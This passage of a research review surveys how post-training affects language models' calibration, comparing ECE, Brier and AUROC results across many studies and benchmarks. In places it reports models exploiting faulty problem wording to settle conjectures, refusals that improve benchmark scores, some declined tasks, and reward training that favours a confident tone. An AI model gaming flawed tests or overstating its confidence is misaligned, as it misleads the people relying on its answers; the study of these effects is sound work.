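|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

Reward training makes every confidence figure too high but keeps the figures in the same order. A temperature of 2.5 nearly restores the first two and leaves the last two slightly too low.

This example assumes that the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. In RLHF, the reward depends on what people like, and they may prefer a confident tone. If the reward favours something unrelated to accuracy, training can also change how the model ranks the answers, and adjusting the temperature can't restore the original ranking.

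### How well the evidence supports this account

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct support for Xie and colleagues. It tested the pretrained Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also had Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is what one would expect if preference training harms calibration, but the result comes from a single family of models, and the training stages used different data as well as different losses.

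*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a related method, which rewards a whole response if its final answer is right, pushes the model to extreme confidence on the questions it practises on. Because the model's scores change continuously with its input, the argument goes, similar questions also receive extreme confidence, whether or not the model can answer them. The paper presents this as a reason to use its own training method, which handles confidence separately.

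*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on decision tasks. GRPO gave about 3% better accuracy on average, and supervised fine-tuning gave more reliable confidence, as Xie and colleagues would predict. But the models were already extremely overconfident before either kind of training, with most confidences near 1, so GRPO preserved the overconfidence here rather than causing it.

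Supervised training doesn't guarantee calibration either. Chen and colleagues found that the confidence of RoBERTa and T5, which were trained without rewards, kept rising after accuracy levelled off. Zhu and colleagues (2023) identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration in assistants. Leng and colleagues (2025) point to the reward models, which often score confident replies more highly whether or not they are right. There is therefore good reason to think reward-based training causes overconfidence, but it is probably not the only cause.

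Benchmark scoring may add to the problem. Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, citing work by Kalai and colleagues. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns none, so a developer who trains for high scores also trains the model to guess.

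### Is the chat format to blame?

Researchers normally test an assistant in its chat format, which marks who wrote each piece of text, but give a pretrained model a plain prompt. The difference in calibration might therefore come from the format rather than the training. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two by also giving post-trained models the plain prompt. They tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on MMLU, and measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters.

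| Model (parameters) | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained, chat | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained, plain | ECE, post-trained, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
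| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. On average, ECE rose by 13.1 percentage points with the plain prompt and by another 2.7 with the chat format, so most of the increase came from training. Within each family, the larger model had the lower ECE after post-training.

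Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues probably used only 285 questions, since fifteen of the eighteen accuracies they report are multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance, which is close to what most of the pretrained models scored. Most of the increases after post-training are much larger than that.

The researchers write that their ECE and Brier score cover all four options, but the small Gemma's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for that. At 58% accuracy, four confidences adding up to at most 1 can't give an average Brier score above about 0.36. A model scored only on its chosen answers, and almost always certain of them, would have an ECE and a Brier score of about 0.42, which fits the reported figures. If the other figures also cover only the chosen answers, the post-trained models' average ECE of 0.22 should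 be compared with the estimate of 0.15 for GPT-4, not with its published 0.074.

### What token probabilities still revealed

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used AUROC to measure how well models' confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, they used the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters on all 14,042 MMLU test questions, without solved examples in the prompt. After they removed the 8.7% of answers that were incomplete, accuracy was 63% and the AUROC was 0.78. Google's PaLM 2 had an AUROC of 0.73.

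These figures cover chosen answers only, so they are better evidence of useful ranking than the temperature result. But they pool 57 subjects, and part of the 0.78 may come from telling easy subjects from hard ones. Also, the GPT-3.5 version tested was trained to follow instructions but not to hold a conversation. Without results for its pretrained version, this test can't show whether post-training reduced its ability to rank answers.

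The main experiment tested whether users could pick up this information from the models' explanations. For each multiple-choice model, the researchers selected 350 MMLU questions spread over different levels of token confidence. For GPT-4o mini, they selected 336 TriviaQA questions in the same way, but measured confidence with P(True). About 40 people per model read the answers with the model's usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

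| Model | AUROC, model | AUROC, people | AUROC, people, adjusted wording | ECE, model | ECE, people | ECE, people, adjusted wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

People did only slightly better than guessing at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, and they overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident without improving their judgement. The AUROC formula printed by Steyvers and colleagues gives no credit for ties. If they applied it literally, people's scores are somewhat too low, because people tend to give round numbers, which often tie.

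Other participants saw explanations with adjusted wording, which opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The researchers kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates improved on both measures. The researchers had chosen the cut-off points to give good results on the same data, but the gain didn't depend on that choice. For GPT-3.5, the average over all possible cut-offs was an AUROC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, still better than with the usual explanations.

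So these models had useful information about their own accuracy that their ordinary explanations did not convey. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. RLHF may favour detailed, convincing explanations because people prefer them, or a model that has given an answer may continue with text that supports it.

### Asking an assistant for a percentage

If post-training distorts token probabilities, the percentage a model states might be a better guide to whether its answer is right. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration*, a peer-reviewed EMNLP 2023 paper. They compared ways of getting confidence estimates from assistants including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on TriviaQA, science questions and TruthfulQA. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities for their answers, often with about half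 the ECE.

This finding is relative, and a confidence estimate with half the error of a bad one can still be misleading. The researchers also had to estimate some probabilities by repeated sampling, so the comparison is partly between stated confidence and agreement among samples.

Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro (2023), in *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages*, compared ChatGPT's stated confidence with its accuracy. They used the 24 May 2023 version on the public website. In each of five European languages, ChatGPT judged the sentiment of 300 tweets and answered 300 multiple-choice questions on common sense. It worked in batches of 15 and gave its confidence in each answer as a percentage.

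In English, ChatGPT was right on 70.0% of the common-sense questions but stated an average confidence of 85.4%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.8 points, almost the same as the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it was overconfident at nearly every confidence level. ECEs in the other languages were similar, from 15.7 to 21.8. ECEs on the sentiment task were somewhat lower, from 10.1 to 15.6. ChatGPT never stated a confidence below 50% on either task, although about a third of its answers were wrong.

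Discarding answers below a confidence threshold didn't change accuracy on the common-sense questions until the threshold passed 75%. On sentiment, it made no difference at thresholds up to 70%.

One reason may be that few answers had confidence below 75%. If a tenth of the English answers fell below that level and half of those were right, discarding them would raise accuracy only from 70% to about 72%, a change easily missed on a chart. Accuracy improved above the threshold in most languages, though some results at 90% and above went down, probably because few answers remained. ChatGPT's percentages therefore carried some information at the upper end, but much less than a scale from 0 to 100 suggests.

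The two 2023 papers can both be right. Tian and colleagues show that asking for a percentage often worked better than the alternatives, but the answer could still be of little use to a user, as Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro show.

### Overconfidence in a model's own responses

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked their six models for confidence, using P(True), a percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They asked about each of the four options in every question, so only a quarter of the proposed answers were right. In the chat format, the average ECE was 0.29 for P(True), 0.50 for phrases and 0.61 for percentages. The pretrained versions did better with all three, at 0.10, 0.34 and 0.39.

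These figures come from a different test, so they don't contradict Tian and colleagues' results. An assistant normally rates the answer it has chosen, but here it had to rate three wrong answers for every right one. The ratings were still inconsistent. Confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%, but the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method.

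In the next experiment, the researchers put each answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The table gives the average effect, in percentage points, of moving an answer from the user's message to the assistant's turn.

| Method | Rise in confidence, six models | Rise in ECE, six models | Rise in confidence, GPT-5.2 | Rise in ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
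| P(True) | 15.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Stated phrase | 26.8 | 26.1 | 22.2 | 11.3 |

The researchers call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The size of the effect varied widely. With percentages, moving the answer raised confidence by 35.4 points for the larger Qwen3 but by only 1.5 for the larger Llama. The direction was the same on mathematical word problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without answer options.

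Kadavath and colleagues noted that their pretrained models had no way to distinguish text they had written from text someone else had supplied. The chat format marks that difference, and assistants evidently respond to it. But on MMLU the researchers also supplied the answers labeled as the model's own, including many it would not have chosen, so the effect there comes from the label rather than any memory of having worked out the answer. The prompts also differed in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), which may account for part of the gap.

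Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting an assistant's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. This needs no retraining and clearly lowers the ECE. But when the six models gave their confidence as percentages or phrases, their ECE fell by almost exactly as much as their confidence did. Subtracting a constant from every confidence figure could have had much the same effect, without better ranking right answers above wrong ones. There is a hint of better ranking in one group of wrong answers, which got confidence near 0 when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's own. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether the ranking improved overall.

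### Stated and token confidence for the same answers

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two kinds of confidence on the same answers from five small post-trained models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered MMLU-Pro questions, which have up to ten options, and got between 16% and 29% right. After each model chose a letter, a follow-up prompt asked for the probability, between 0 and 1, that its answer was right.

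| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

On average, the models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. Mistral's stated confidence must have averaged about 98%, although Mistral was right little more than a quarter of the time. Llama was fairly well calibrated when judged by its token probabilities, but severely overconfident in what it wrote about the same answers. Asking for a percentage from 0 to 100 instead gave the same pattern for all five models.

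Token probabilities have a built-in advantage over stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. A model that is uncertain among ten lettered options has to divide its probability among them, which lowers the probability of whichever letter it picks. A stated figure isn't constrained in this way, so the model can write "0.95" after a near-random choice.

But the token figures depend on how researchers calculate them. Normalizing the probabilities over the valid letters, as in this table, changed the ECE by an average of 0.149 across the models, tasks and prompts. The largest change was for Mistral on film reviews, where the ECE was 0.891 without this step and 0.066 with it. Most of the model's probability had gone to text other than the permitted labels.

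The models also did not always state their confidence. With one wording of the film review task, only 0.2% of Mistral's replies contained a usable number. Karmakar and Chatterjee left out combinations in which fewer than 80% of replies contained one, so their averages cover only prompts that usually produced a number.

The large gap on MMLU-Pro did not extend to their four easier tasks, where stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse. For single combinations of model, task and prompt, the ECE of stated confidence ranged from about 0.32 lower than that of token probability to 0.30 higher. The lack of a consistent gap on easier tasks may explain much of the disagreement with Tian and colleagues, who tested larger assistants, partly on trivia that such models often know. When a model usually answers correctly, routinely stating high confidence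 does little harm to its calibration.

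## Whether the models of 2025 and 2026 rank their own answers better

The five small models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested did very badly when asked to state their confidence on hard questions. Some frontier models now do much better, but the evidence comes mostly from preprints, several of which each cover one narrow task.

### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their preprint, from July 2026, introduces ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions in four equal categories. Spatial questions ask, for example, where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. Mathematics questions need several exact steps. Word-lookup questions ask for things like the fifth word of a chapter in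 a Harry Potter novel. "Unknowable" questions ask for facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The first author wrote all the questions and keeps them private, so that models can't learn the answers in training.

Each model answered every question three times, choosing one of four options and stating the probability that its choice was right. In the prompt, 100 meant certainty and 25 meant a random guess. The researchers counted refusals and unusable replies as random answers with 25% confidence.

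Their main measure is the Brier score. A model that guesses at random and always says 25% is right a quarter of the time. Its squared error is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 when it is right and 0.25² = 0.0625 when it is wrong, so its expected score is

$$0.25 \times 0.5625 + 0.75 \times 0.0625 = 0.1875$$

The table shows 11 of the models and the one human tester. The last column is the Brier score each would have had if its confidence in every answer had equaled its overall accuracy.

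| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
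| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Human tester | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, slightly better than the human tester's 0.105. Five models scored worse than the guessing baseline: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

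That result makes some of them look worse than they are, because the baseline assumes an accuracy of only 25%, and at that accuracy always stating low confidence earns a good Brier score. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than they would have by always stating a confidence equal to their own accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same, and Sonnet 4 did slightly worse.

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. It nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its reliability curve was almost flat. Subtracting its squared ECE from its Brier score leaves about 0.249, almost the same as the 0.247 for constant confidence, so a user could learn almost nothing from its stated confidence about which answers were right. The same subtraction leaves about 0.098 for Opus 4.6, compared with 0.182 for constant confidence. Opus 4.6 used the whole range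 of confidence, and its accuracy rose with its stated confidence.

### Newer versions and smaller models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that newer models are not always better calibrated, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out after the Gemini 2.5 models and scored worse than both. But Flash-Lite is a small model, and the clearer comparison is between successive versions of the same product. The Brier score fell with every new version of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and it halved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Higher accuracy explains only part of this. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, the Brier score fell by 0.088, while the score for constant confidence fell by only 0.038.

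The paper also stresses that more accurate models are not always better calibrated. Its main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. But Gemini's Brier score is the same as Opus 4.6's to three decimal places. Their scores on a smoothed version of the ECE differ more, at 0.115 for Gemini and 0.059 for Opus. Across all 15 models, the rankings by accuracy and by Brier score are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

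GPT-5 took the test at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it works through a problem before answering. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so some reasoning seems to help but more may not. The paper reports that larger models consistently did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133) both beat GPT-5 at low effort.

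Refusals may have improved Nano's score, since it gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. Most refusals across the benchmark came on word-lookup questions, and most of those were about copyright. A refusal carries an average penalty of 0.1875, whereas a wrong answer given with 90% confidence carries a penalty of 0.81. A model that declines questions it would have got wrong can therefore improve its score even if it has no ability to estimate its own accuracy.

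### How much 200 questions and one person can show

With 200 questions, a Brier score near 0.10 has a standard error of up to about 0.02. The ranges in the paper are narrower because they cover only the variation between runs on the same questions. The test is therefore too imprecise to rank Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and the human tester. But the differences between Opus 4.1 and 4.6, and between each of them and Flash-Lite, are too large to be due to the choice of questions alone.

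The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question, so it doesn't show how well people in general would do. The volunteer's reported accuracies in the four categories are 88%, 92%, 56% and 28%. These average 66%, but the paper gives 70.5% overall, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

The mix of questions also makes it easier to score well, because a model can do fairly well by recognizing the unknowable questions and stating 25% for those and high confidence for the rest. That skill is useful, but it is easier than telling right answers from wrong ones within a category. The human tester apparently did both, since giving each answer the average accuracy of its category would have produced a Brier score of about 0.157, much worse than the tester's 0.105 (lower is better).

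Strong models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often, which suggests that some answers were guessable. The prompt may have led them to state 25% by giving that as the figure for a random guess.

### Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam comes closest to a single calibration test across several generations of models. It has 2,500 expert-level questions on dozens of subjects, and was created by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, who published it in *Nature* in January 2026 (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2026). About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest have short answers. Models give an answer and state their confidence in it, and another language model marks the answer. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports accuracy and a root-mean-square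 (RMS) calibration error based on the stated confidence.

When the benchmark came out, models were typically right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the way the organizers chose the questions made them look worse. People submitted over 70,000 questions, but human reviewers considered only the roughly 13,000 that several frontier models had failed to answer correctly.

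This filter can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a calibrated model answers 10,000 submitted questions with 90% confidence and gets 9,000 right. If the organizers keep only the 1,000 it got wrong, the model has 90% confidence and 0% accuracy on the finished test. The filter affects later models less because they played no part in it, although they may share some of the earlier models' mistakes.

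Low accuracy also leaves more room for overconfidence. A model that always reports 100% confidence has a calibration error of about 100 minus its accuracy in percent, so the error is 97 points at 3% accuracy and 50 points at 50% accuracy, even though the model's confidence is the same. The table compares each reported error with the error such a model would have at the same accuracy. The model names for the 2026 results come from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* as of May 2026, except for the top two entries in the newest leaderboard, from autumn 2026.

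| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| Second most accurate, autumn 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
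| Most accurate, autumn 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is 38 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy is 44 points higher. The lower error could come entirely from better answers, since it is close to the error of a model that always reports 100% confidence. GPT-5.4 Pro, however, was less overconfident. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the RMS error, so GPT-5.4 Pro's average confidence was at most about 82%. For the second most accurate model in autumn 2026, the limit is about 67%.

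Progress has also been uneven. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, reported that those two models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors. By August 2025, the lowest error on the leaderboard, then published as Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 34, for a model with 20.3% accuracy. The most accurate model of autumn 2026 has a higher error, 39, even though it is far more accurate and so has less room for overconfidence.

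Some of the remaining error may be due to mistakes in the answer key. If a model confidently gives the right answer and the key is wrong, the response is scored as overconfident. In July 2025, a FutureHouse investigation suggested that around 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, according to an earlier version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The organizers partly replicated this finding and later launched a continually updated version of the exam.

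These errors don't measure ranking, and the leaderboard has no AUROC, so it can't show whether ranking has improved.

### When the true chance of being right is known

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. Overall, their more confident answers were more often right. The models were overconfident on law-school logic problems and when judging whether given answers were made up, but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

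To study the effect of difficulty, the researchers created LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and the minimum age they have reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual chance for any guess, so the researchers can check the confidence in a single answer, which ordinary questions do not allow.

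The models' stated confidence that a guess was within 1 year averaged 34.2%, but the actual chance was only 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. The models were more confident when the margin was wider, but the increase was too small. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect.

The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than the six ordinary chat models.

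| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated confidence and actual chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |

A value of 1 in the last row would mean that a model's confidence did not change with difficulty, because its overconfidence would grow by exactly as much as its chance of success fell. Claude Haiku 3's value was 0.996.

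The two groups guessed about equally well, so the reasoning models' advantage came from rating their guesses better. Reasoning may not be the cause, since the groups also differ in the models' age and size. LifeEval is also unusual because the prompt states how close the guess must be, which indicates how hard the question is. A high correlation shows that a model distinguished hard questions from easy ones. With most questions, a model has to detect its own mistake without such a clue.

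Both this study and ConfidenceBench tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini had the lowest ECE of all 11 models on LifeEval, 0.025, but its ECE on ConfidenceBench was 0.198. Sonnet's was 0.063 on LifeEval and 0.169 on ConfidenceBench. Both studies used stated confidence, so the kind of question probably explains much of the difference.

### Forecasting success on open conjectures

In the preprint *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to predict whether it could solve unsolved mathematical problems. The model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be little known and half moderately well known. On 12 August 2026, it gave each one a probability of success.

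The model then worked on all the problems until 1 September, using web searches, calculations and several copies of itself in parallel. Its solutions came with formal proofs that a computer could check, though some of the proofs assume geometric facts that the proof software can't yet express.

The researchers excluded 13 conjectures from their main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including five that it had wrongly listed as open. The other five had faulty wording. Three were not clear true-or-false questions, and two left out conditions, an omission the model exploited to answer them.

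It solved 9 of the remaining 87. Its average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351. Khaitan and colleagues note that a forecast of 50% for every problem would have scored better, at 0.25. But the model had to list only problems it expected to solve, so it could not give a forecast below 50%. The best Brier score it could have achieved was 0.224, by giving 100% to the nine problems it solved and 50% to the others. Being asked for a full hundred problems may also have led it to include some it doubted, since nearly half its forecasts were between 50% and 59%.

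This doesn't excuse the overconfidence, because a calibrated model that selects problems by its own confidence stays calibrated on them. That isn't true of a model tested on questions chosen because other models failed them. The model also had more time and help afterward than in the one or two sessions it had based its selection on.

The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes, its standard error is about 0.10, which puts it only about two standard errors above guessing. The successes were also not independent, because one argument solved two linked problems and another solved three.

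A mathematician could still have saved effort by starting with the problems that had the highest forecasts. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about 7% of the time. The study provides some evidence that the forecasts were useful for ranking problems, but it covers only one model, one branch of mathematics, and problems the model predicted it could solve.

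### Confidence in guesses about an author's age

The preprint *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, mentioned earlier for its reversed confidence, used only three texts. A 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old had each answered "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand for extra credit in a college biology course. Six models had to match the texts with the writers' ages and sexes and state their confidence in each match. Five of the models were current or nearly current, and the sixth was GPT-4o from 2024, included for comparison.

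The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the version that gave no background information. The correlations pool four versions of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
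| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the relationship was very weak. Two models showed no detectable relationship between confidence and accuracy, and three were more confident when they were wrong.

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, whereas the older GPT-4o's was 60 points too high. But GPT-4o's confidence had at least ranked its answers, though badly, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did not rank them at all and so didn't help to pick out its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined the task in some sessions, which GPT-4o never did.

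The researcher chose these texts because they go against expectations. The 17-year-old's text is the most formal and cautious, while the 45-year-old's is about hockey tickets. Confident mistakes are likely because a cue that is usually reliable is misleading here, as on the HANS test for T5. The study collected 3,225 judgments, but they all concern the same three texts, and a model that is confidently wrong about one of them can get a negative correlation. The significance tests also treat the judgments as independent, which makes the weakest results, for Claude and Gemini, less certain than they look.

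### A model that is always sure

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, a preprint under review, tested the on-device language model that Apple offers to developers. It has about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. On the factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, its AUROC was 0.471, and its ECE was 70.1 points. Of its answers to these questions, 67.9% were wrong but had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

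Three other small models were hardly better at ranking their answers to the same questions. Gemma-3-4B had an AUROC of 0.47, Ministral-3B 0.50 and Llama-3.2-3B 0.52. However, the Apple model gave a confident answer to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as those asking about something that doesn't exist, compared with 7% to 26% for the others.

The wording of its answers was not a useful guide to their correctness either. The researchers trained classifiers to tell its confident right answers from its confident wrong ones using 15 features that a user could see, including length, hedging and stated confidence. The better classifier had an AUROC of only 0.566.

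But agreement among the model's answers ranked them better than its stated confidence did. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question and measured how well they agreed, the AUROC was 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on mathematical word problems, compared with 0.529 and 0.519 for stated confidence. Agreement had also ranked a GPT-3 model's answers well in 2022. However, generating several answers to every question is a real burden on a phone, and the evidence here comes from one model and two kinds of question.

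### What pretrained models rank well

In the preprint *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of recent pretrained models, which are copies saved at different stages of training, before any chat training. They measured confidence as the total probability of a model's most likely answer across its different wordings. Marin 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.886 on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

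A model can achieve this largely by recognizing which questions are hard. To check, the researchers took questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong. Both checkpoints faced the same question, so its difficulty can't explain why one answer deserves more confidence. On these questions, the AUROC fell to 0.760.

Even this figure may be partly due to later checkpoints usually knowing more. In the corresponding test of Marin on TriviaQA, a rule that gave later checkpoints higher confidence regardless of the question had an AUROC of 0.783. An estimator trained on the later checkpoints themselves reached 0.825 on the *Jeopardy!* questions. The models' internal states therefore contained more information about which answers were right than their answer probabilities did.
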